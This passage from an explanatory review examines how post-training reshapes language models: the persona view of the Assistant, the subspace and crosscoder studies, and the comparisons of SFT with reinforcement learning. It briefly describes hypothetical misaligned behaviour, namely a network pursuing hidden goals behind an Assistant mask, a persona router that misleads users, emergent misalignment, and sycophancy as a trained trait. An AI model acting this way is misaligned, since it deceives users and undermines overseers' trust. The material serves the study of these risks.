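Code that nobody requested makes the malicious character the most likely one, but the same code leaves the probabilities unchanged if it was requested, because all three characters would have written it. This reproduces both emergent misalignment and the effect of inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but the example shows why identical code can have different effects.

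The researchers also cite behavioural evidence. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and one Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. The researchers see no reason for post-training to reward such statements, which are normal for the human characters in pretraining text.

Evidence from inside the network bears more directly on reuse. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis", a direction with the assistant at one end, close to helpful professional characters. Steering towards the other end seems to make a model stop identifying as an AI. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. This suggests that post-training moved the model to a particular region of a space of characters that pretraining had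 built. As with refusal, part of this space in recent base models may come from text about earlier chatbots, which Marks and colleagues say appears to influence the characters that current assistants play.

### Who or what controls the character

Even if the Assistant is a character inherited from pretraining, post-training could have built something new that controls it. Marks and colleagues order the possibilities by how much agency, or pursuit of goals, would lie outside the character.

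In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as a mask, which it could drop in unusual circumstances. In the "operating system" view, at the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character it simulates. Post-training can then change the character or add something simple like a content filter without giving the simulator goals.

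On the "router" view, which lies between them, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects a persona. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying version of Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads the user although neither character lies. Such a router would resemble the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found, a small new part that controls old abilities.

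Another persona may also be behind the Assistant, like an actor who might distort a role for personal reasons. Or the model may be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, without the Assistant intending it.

One experiment counts against the simplest operating-system view. Researchers wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip and ended just before the result. One task was a probability question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and the other was a harmful request. Claude completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1%. Over 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

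Nothing about only simulating users would lead a network to favour the Assistant's preferences. But the network could have adopted those preferences itself, it could be predicting stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits could be affecting everything it writes. Each view can explain the result, and Marks and colleagues say their observations provide little evidence for choosing among them. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic, where all three researchers work, hasn't released the base model.

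The account can also explain an assistant's mistakes. Assistants sometimes miscount the letters in a word or contradict themselves within a few lines, which few human characters would do. The researchers attribute such errors to an author who is trying to portray the character but lacks the skill. That is plausible, but it means few mistakes could count against the theory.

They also acknowledge that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much post-training reuses existing features. Minder and colleagues found features that appear only in the chat model, including some for refusal. This shows that post-training adds something, but it is unclear whether these features extend the Assistant or form a separate mechanism.

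Evidence on whether post-training mainly elicits existing abilities is also mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, whereas the small models studied by Donoway and colleagues (2025) seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to create more opportunities for goals outside any persona, although they didn't find the persona theory less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think the theory is most likely to fail if developers train models for work unlike that of any character in the pretraining text, such as interpreting industrial sensors or directly running hundreds of factories.

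## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Several earlier findings suggest that whether post-training creates new modules depends on the training method. Distillation and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) added more attention heads to reasoning circuits than reinforcement learning did, and steering a base model recovered much more of the gains from reinforcement learning than of those from distillation. SFT may therefore build new modules, while reinforcement learning makes better use of existing ones. A fair test would apply both methods to the same base model, use the same training material and compare the resulting models after similar changes in behaviour, but few experiments do all three.

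### Moving a subspace or using it differently

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, put the proposal into a formula. They approximate the probability that a model shows a certain behaviour as

p ≈ σ(βᵀ[z + τ]), with z = Uᵀφ.

Here φ lists the activity of a few selected neurons, U is a small set of directions, or subspace, in which that activity reflects the behaviour, and z is the current state's position in that subspace. The readout β weights each coordinate, τ shifts the threshold, and σ turns the result into a probability.

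Suppose there is only one direction, with β = 2, τ = 0 and z = −1. The probability is then σ(−2), or 12%. Training could raise it to 88% in three ways. It could shift the model's states so that z becomes 1, change the readout by raising τ to 2, or turn U towards a different pattern of neuron activity that already has the value 1. Wang and colleagues call changing U *rewriting* and the other two changes *reweighting*. Rewriting doesn't require a new feature, because an old direction may have rotated.

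To find U, the team trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour from few neurons, then extracted the main directions in which those neurons' activity varied. They compared two subspaces of r dimensions by their overlap,

S = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖² / r,

which is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

They applied the method to 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, studying sycophancy and repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. The classifiers needed only 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. Neurons in different models don't correspond, so the team looked for combinations of neuron activity that rose and fell together across models on the same examples. For sycophancy, the best-matching combinations had an average correlation of 0.94 between models, compared with 0.37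 for random neurons. Some of this agreement is expected because they chose each model's neurons for separating the same two groups of examples.

The controlled runs all started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The team trained it to show more or less of each behaviour, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. Each cell lists the result of training for more of the behaviour, followed by the result of training for less. The behaviour score is the rate of repeated text or the preference for sycophantic answers.

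| Behaviour | Training | Overlap with base subspace | Behaviour score | Separation kept by base subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.72, 0.37 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Repetition | DPO | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.40, 0.43 | 1.10, 1.05 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.94, 0.56 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.33 | 0.97, 0.81 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.47, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.99 |
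| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.30 | 0.88, 0.82 |

The average overlap was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while "reward optimization" mostly reweights it.

The behaviour scores weaken this conclusion, because DPO hardly changed what the model did. The sycophancy scores of the two SFT models differ by 0.32, and those of the two DPO models by 0.04. The DPO model trained to repeat itself did so slightly *less* than the one trained not to, although it assigned slightly more probability to repetitive text. We would expect a method that barely changes behaviour to leave the subspace in place. It would be fairer to compare SFT and DPO checkpoints with equal changes in behaviour.

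The last column suggests that even SFT did not rewrite much. It shows how well the base model's subspace separates the two groups of examples in the trained model, relative to the trained model's own subspace. By the team's standard, a value far below 1 would mean the behaviour had moved elsewhere, but the values after SFT were between 0.81 and 0.97.

Some of the apparent movement may also come from the classifier. The distances reported for DPO on repetition imply subspaces of 25 dimensions. An overlap of 0.96, with an average angle of 3.6°, results if 24 dimensions stay exactly the same and one is replaced. The run in the other direction fits two replacements. Most likely, the classifier picked one or two different neurons, which can easily happen when several carry similar signals.

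The reweighting half of the claim has less support. The team's measurements of z and β varied with the behaviour and the method used, and they acknowledge that a stable subspace doesn't show what else changed. All the reward runs also used DPO, so the comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

### The same problems, but different text

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning by training the same model with each method on the same mathematics problems, using similar settings. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics performance slightly and did little damage to other abilities, while SFT improved it more but did more damage. Both methods changed the query and key weights most, and these weights set the attention patterns. Reinforcement learning had also strengthened hint-following through attention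 patterns.

SFT made larger changes overall than reinforcement learning did and affected the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers more. Rajani and colleagues suspected that these changes caused the loss of knowledge, so they repeated the training with parts of the network frozen. Scores rose on a set of graduate-level science questions but fell on other tests, so the experiment didn't settle whether they were right. They write in their subtitle that reinforcement learning "amplifies existing capabilities" and SFT "replaces them", but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

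In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues looked at features as well as scores. They trained two base models on one set of mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Test | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
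| Qwen3 4B | SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciQ | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

In the larger model, supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics but greatly reduced accuracy on common-sense questions. The smaller model's rise from 20.1% to 50.5% on CommonsenseQA probably doesn't reflect new common sense. Each question has five options, so the base model was scoring at chance level, and training on mathematics may have taught it to answer multiple-choice questions properly.

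The team trained crosscoders to compare each tuned model with its base. SFT produced many features nearly exclusive to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same difference. The SFT features also appeared early. The team compared the 50 most model-specific features at checkpoints a fifth of an epoch apart. Many of them stayed the same under SFT, but under reinforcement learning the list kept changing until near the end.

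Minder and colleagues showed that the kind of penalty these crosscoders used makes weakened features look absent, so the counts are probably too high. The difference between the methods may also be exaggerated, because a method that changes the strength of more features creates more opportunities for this error.

Shi and colleagues then searched for features behind the wider gains from reinforcement learning. They took questions that only the trained model answered correctly and kept the features that were more active in that model on all five general tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models made those models answer between 12.5% and 56% correctly.

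The selection of questions makes both results look stronger than they are. The base model had answered all of them incorrectly, so any disturbance that changed its answers could raise its score but not lower it. On a question with four options, a random switch to another option would be correct a third of the time. Some of the gains exceed that, which supports the team's view that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. Repeating the test with random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen features.

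*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports reuse. It used one fixed dictionary of features throughout training and found that features related to format became more active, while those related to content became less active. Training also suppressed features linked to failures such as garbled characters and endless blank lines. In one long run, the model learned to skip the reasoning on problems it knew, and its answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9. It still wrote solutions of normal length on other tests, and its reasoning features stayed stable.

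By contrast, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports that one feature found only in the trained version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is enough to steer its use of tools. But some crosscoders reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so a feature in that part is exclusive by design. Like the chat-only features, the tool-use feature could also be an old direction that became active in a new context.

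### How far the weights move

A comparison of weights doesn't depend on a choice of task or dictionary. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, a 2026 study, compares base models with post-trained versions in eight configurations from four families. All 291 to 339 weight arrays in each model had changed, but the average cosine similarity between blocks of old and new weights was above 0.99, and the relative distance was below 0.13.

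These two figures contain nearly the same information. Treat the old weights W as one long arrow and the new weights W′ as another. The relative distance is

d = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖.

If the relative distance d is 0.13, the tip of the new arrow lies on a sphere centered on the tip of the old arrow, with a radius of 13% of the old arrow's length. The angle between the arrows is largest when the new arrow is tangent to the sphere, and its cosine is then √(1 − 0.13²), or about 0.992. The cosine must therefore be at least 0.99 whenever d is 0.13, so the study has one finding here, about size, and no separate finding about structure.

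He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, claim to have found more specific laws. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U and V are matched pairs of directions, one on the output side and one on the input side, and Σ contains a strength for each pair, its singular value. (This U is unrelated to the subspace above.) They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and with the version distilled from R1, and found that post-training approximately does two things. It multiplies all the singular values by the same factor α, and it rotates both sets of directions by the same rotation Q:

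W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ.

He and Cao conclude that pretraining forms a model's basic directions and post-training only rotates them. They report the same pattern for reinforcement learning, so it looks similar to supervised fine-tuning on this measure.

To test the scaling, the researchers replaced the tuned models' singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. The instruction-tuned model scored 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 85.1% before the replacement. With singular values from a different base model, it scored zero. To test the rotation, the researchers undid it on one side only, which also reduced the score to zero. Copying the rotation from the other side restored the score to 84.5%.

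The shared rotation sounds like strong evidence for reuse, but almost any small change to a matrix would produce it. Take a matrix with only two pairs of directions, of strengths 1 and 0.99, and change one off-diagonal entry:

W = [1, 0; 0, 0.99] → [1, 0.02; 0, 0.99].

The relative distance is only 1.4%, yet the singular vectors on one side rotate by 31.4° and those on the other by 32.0°. A small change can easily mix singular vectors with nearly equal singular values, and it mixes them almost equally on both sides. The two rotations can differ noticeably only if the change is large compared with the singular values involved. Their similarity is therefore mostly another sign that post-training changes the weights little.

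Similarly, the zero scores occur because undoing the rotation on one side mismatches the pairs of directions, which gives a matrix far from both the base and the tuned one. The scores therefore don't show that the rotation contains what the model learned in post-training.

### The claim that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted how many individual weights change. In ten published models, reinforcement learning or preference training, which they group together, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

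They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than those from the first runs. With reinforcement learning, the score on MATH500 was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% originally. More than 90% of the new models' weights ended up with the same values as in the first runs.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replied that most of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Models usually keep them in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.1, the values it can store are about 0.0005 apart, and near 0.001, about 0.000008 apart. If training adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.1, rounding erases the change. The same update moves a weight of 0.001 by one step of 0.000008, but Mukherjee and colleagues counted any difference up to 0.00001 as no change.

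With a test suited to the format, Zhu and colleagues still found a difference between the methods, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored more precisely.

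*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity to rounding combined with small learning rates. Supervised fine-tuning can use larger steps, but reinforcement learning became unstable in the paper's experiments at learning rates above about 0.000005. The learning rates that work in practice for reinforcement learning are therefore small enough that rounding erases many weight changes.

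Zhu and colleagues think rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the training software keeps its running totals in a more precise format. They propose that the pretrained weights steer reinforcement learning away from a matrix's strongest directions, and that rounding then hides the smallest changes. Five models trained from the same starting point, on different data and with different algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one layer's query weights, the overlap between two runs was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. In another experiment, training only the weights behind the strongest directions worked worst, while training small weights outside that group closely followed the normal run.

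### Why small and sparse changes settle little

A small change in the weights can still add a function. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, filled with random numbers of typical size s, has a total length (Frobenius norm) of 4,096s, but its strongest link between an input pattern and an output direction (its largest singular value) is only about 128s. A change of 13% of the total length is about 530s. If all of it went into one such link, that link would be about four times as strong as any the matrix had before. Trained matrices have stronger leading links than random ones, so the ratio would be lower in practice, but it would still leave room for a new function.

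Training can work with far less than that. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which reinforcement learning worked as well as normal when it could add only a single pair of directions to each weight matrix. The wrapper in the counting networks would also barely affect an average over all weights, since Jain and colleagues removed it by disabling 5 to 15 neurons.

The changed subnetwork isn't a module either. In a model with 8 billion weights, it would contain 400 million to 2.4 billion of them (5% to 30%). Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread about evenly over almost all the matrices, and the changes to a typical matrix spanned more than 99% of its possible directions. Resetting all these weights would restore the earlier model, removing everything the training had taught and not just the ability to do one kind of task.

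Which weights change also seems to depend little on the skill being trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues changed the data, the algorithm and the random seed together, 59% of the weights changed in one run were also changed in the other, compared with 23% expected by chance. If training built a separate module for each skill, training on mathematics and training on general preferences should change mostly different weights.

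### The method or the text

In most of these comparisons, SFT and reinforcement learning differ in training data as well as training method, because only reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. Shi and colleagues used the same problems for both methods but still trained the SFT model on a teacher's reasoning, so a feature found only in that model could represent the teacher's style.

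Mukherjee and colleagues separated the two factors by looking at unusual combinations. Rejection fine-tuning is SFT but uses the model's own answers, and DPO can use answers unlike anything the model would write:

| Training | Text close to the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | yes | 91.2% |
| Repeated rejection fine-tuning | yes | 69.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | no | 6.8% |
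| DPO after SFT on similar data | yes | 81.4% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers | no | 7.7% |

The source of the training text predicts sparsity better than the training method does. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so it needs to change less to learn from them. But some of the runs came from different projects and may have used different learning rates. The learning rate alone can create or remove sparsity, so the table can't fully separate its effect from that of the text.

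Performance depends on the training method as well as the text. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares rejection fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by GRPO on the same prompts, so that both methods learn from the model's own answers. GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on new problems of the same kind, and still led by 7.7 points when rejection fine-tuning was repeated with fresh answers. This agrees with the artificial-language experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, in which learning from failures helped a model avoid invalid shortcuts. On problems of a different kind, GRPO's lead on one set of prompts was only 3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to 8.5.

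The common summary that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises doesn't always hold either. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in six sizes of Qwen3. SFT gave the best result in 15 of 18 cases where the test came from the training dataset. On tests from other datasets, GRPO won more often, in 29 of 54 cases against 19 for SFT, but its average lead was less than one point.

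Rejection fine-tuning would be a better comparison with reinforcement learning than distillation is for testing whether post-training creates new components. If rejection fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, produced few new features and added few heads to a circuit, the additions seen after ordinary SFT would come mainly from the unfamiliar text. If it added as many as ordinary SFT does, the training method would be the more likely cause.
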